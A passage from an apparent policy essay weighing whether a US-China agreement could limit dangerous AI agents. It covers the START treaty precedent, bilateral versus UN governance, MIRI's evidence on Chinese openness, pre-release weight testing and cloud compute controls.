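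Even agreements that inspectors can check don't always last. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) treats the 1991 START treaty, which cut American and Soviet nuclear forces, as perhaps the closest precedent for a limit on AI. START's latest successor, New START, expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. Perry World House blames its lapse on the war in Ukraine and American concern about China's growing arsenal.

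### Two countries or the United Nations?

Beijing wants the UN to have a central role in governing AI. Its strongest argument is that agents and their victims can be anywhere, so a rule written by only two countries will leave gaps and seem illegitimate to everyone else. Zheng accepts that Washington and Beijing should reach agreements first but thinks these should grow into a wider system. But the UN process is slow and Trump rejects global regulation, so a deal between the two governments is more likely in the near term.

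MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects evidence that Beijing would be willing to negotiate. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American organisation that favours an international halt to the development of superintelligence, so it has good reason to choose the most encouraging quotations. The paper cites Xi's call in July for measures "to forestall loss of control" and a Chinese ambassador's 2023 statement that humanity must be able to press a stop button. These statements show that senior officials take the danger seriously, at least in public. But none of the official statements in the paper accepts a specific limit on what Chinese companies may train or release.

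### Can a two-country deal bind agents that anyone can download?

No agreement can recall the copies of Kimi K3 that people already have, but the two governments could act on future models, because American and Chinese companies build most of the strongest ones. They could require companies to show, before publishing a model's weights, that the model gives little help with biological weapons, for instance. Everyone could see whether a company had published the weights, but not whether it had tested the model honestly.

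China would give up more than the United States under such a rule, since its companies rely more on open weights. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that Beijing would see American pressure for the rule as a way to hold back Chinese industry. But in October China proposed restricting exports of certain advanced models, so it may want some limits for its own reasons.

The two governments could also act through the companies that rent out computing power. Few criminals own enough chips to run Kimi K3 at full size, and most of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and China. If cloud companies in both countries checked their customers and cut off those who ran attacks, criminals would have far fewer places to run the most capable agents.

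An agreement that relies on controlling hardware would work only while capable agents need large amounts of it. Open models that run on a single chip are well behind the best models but are improving, and a company in a third country could publish a strong model at any time. A two-country deal could therefore delay the spread of dangerous agents, perhaps by a few years, but not stop it.
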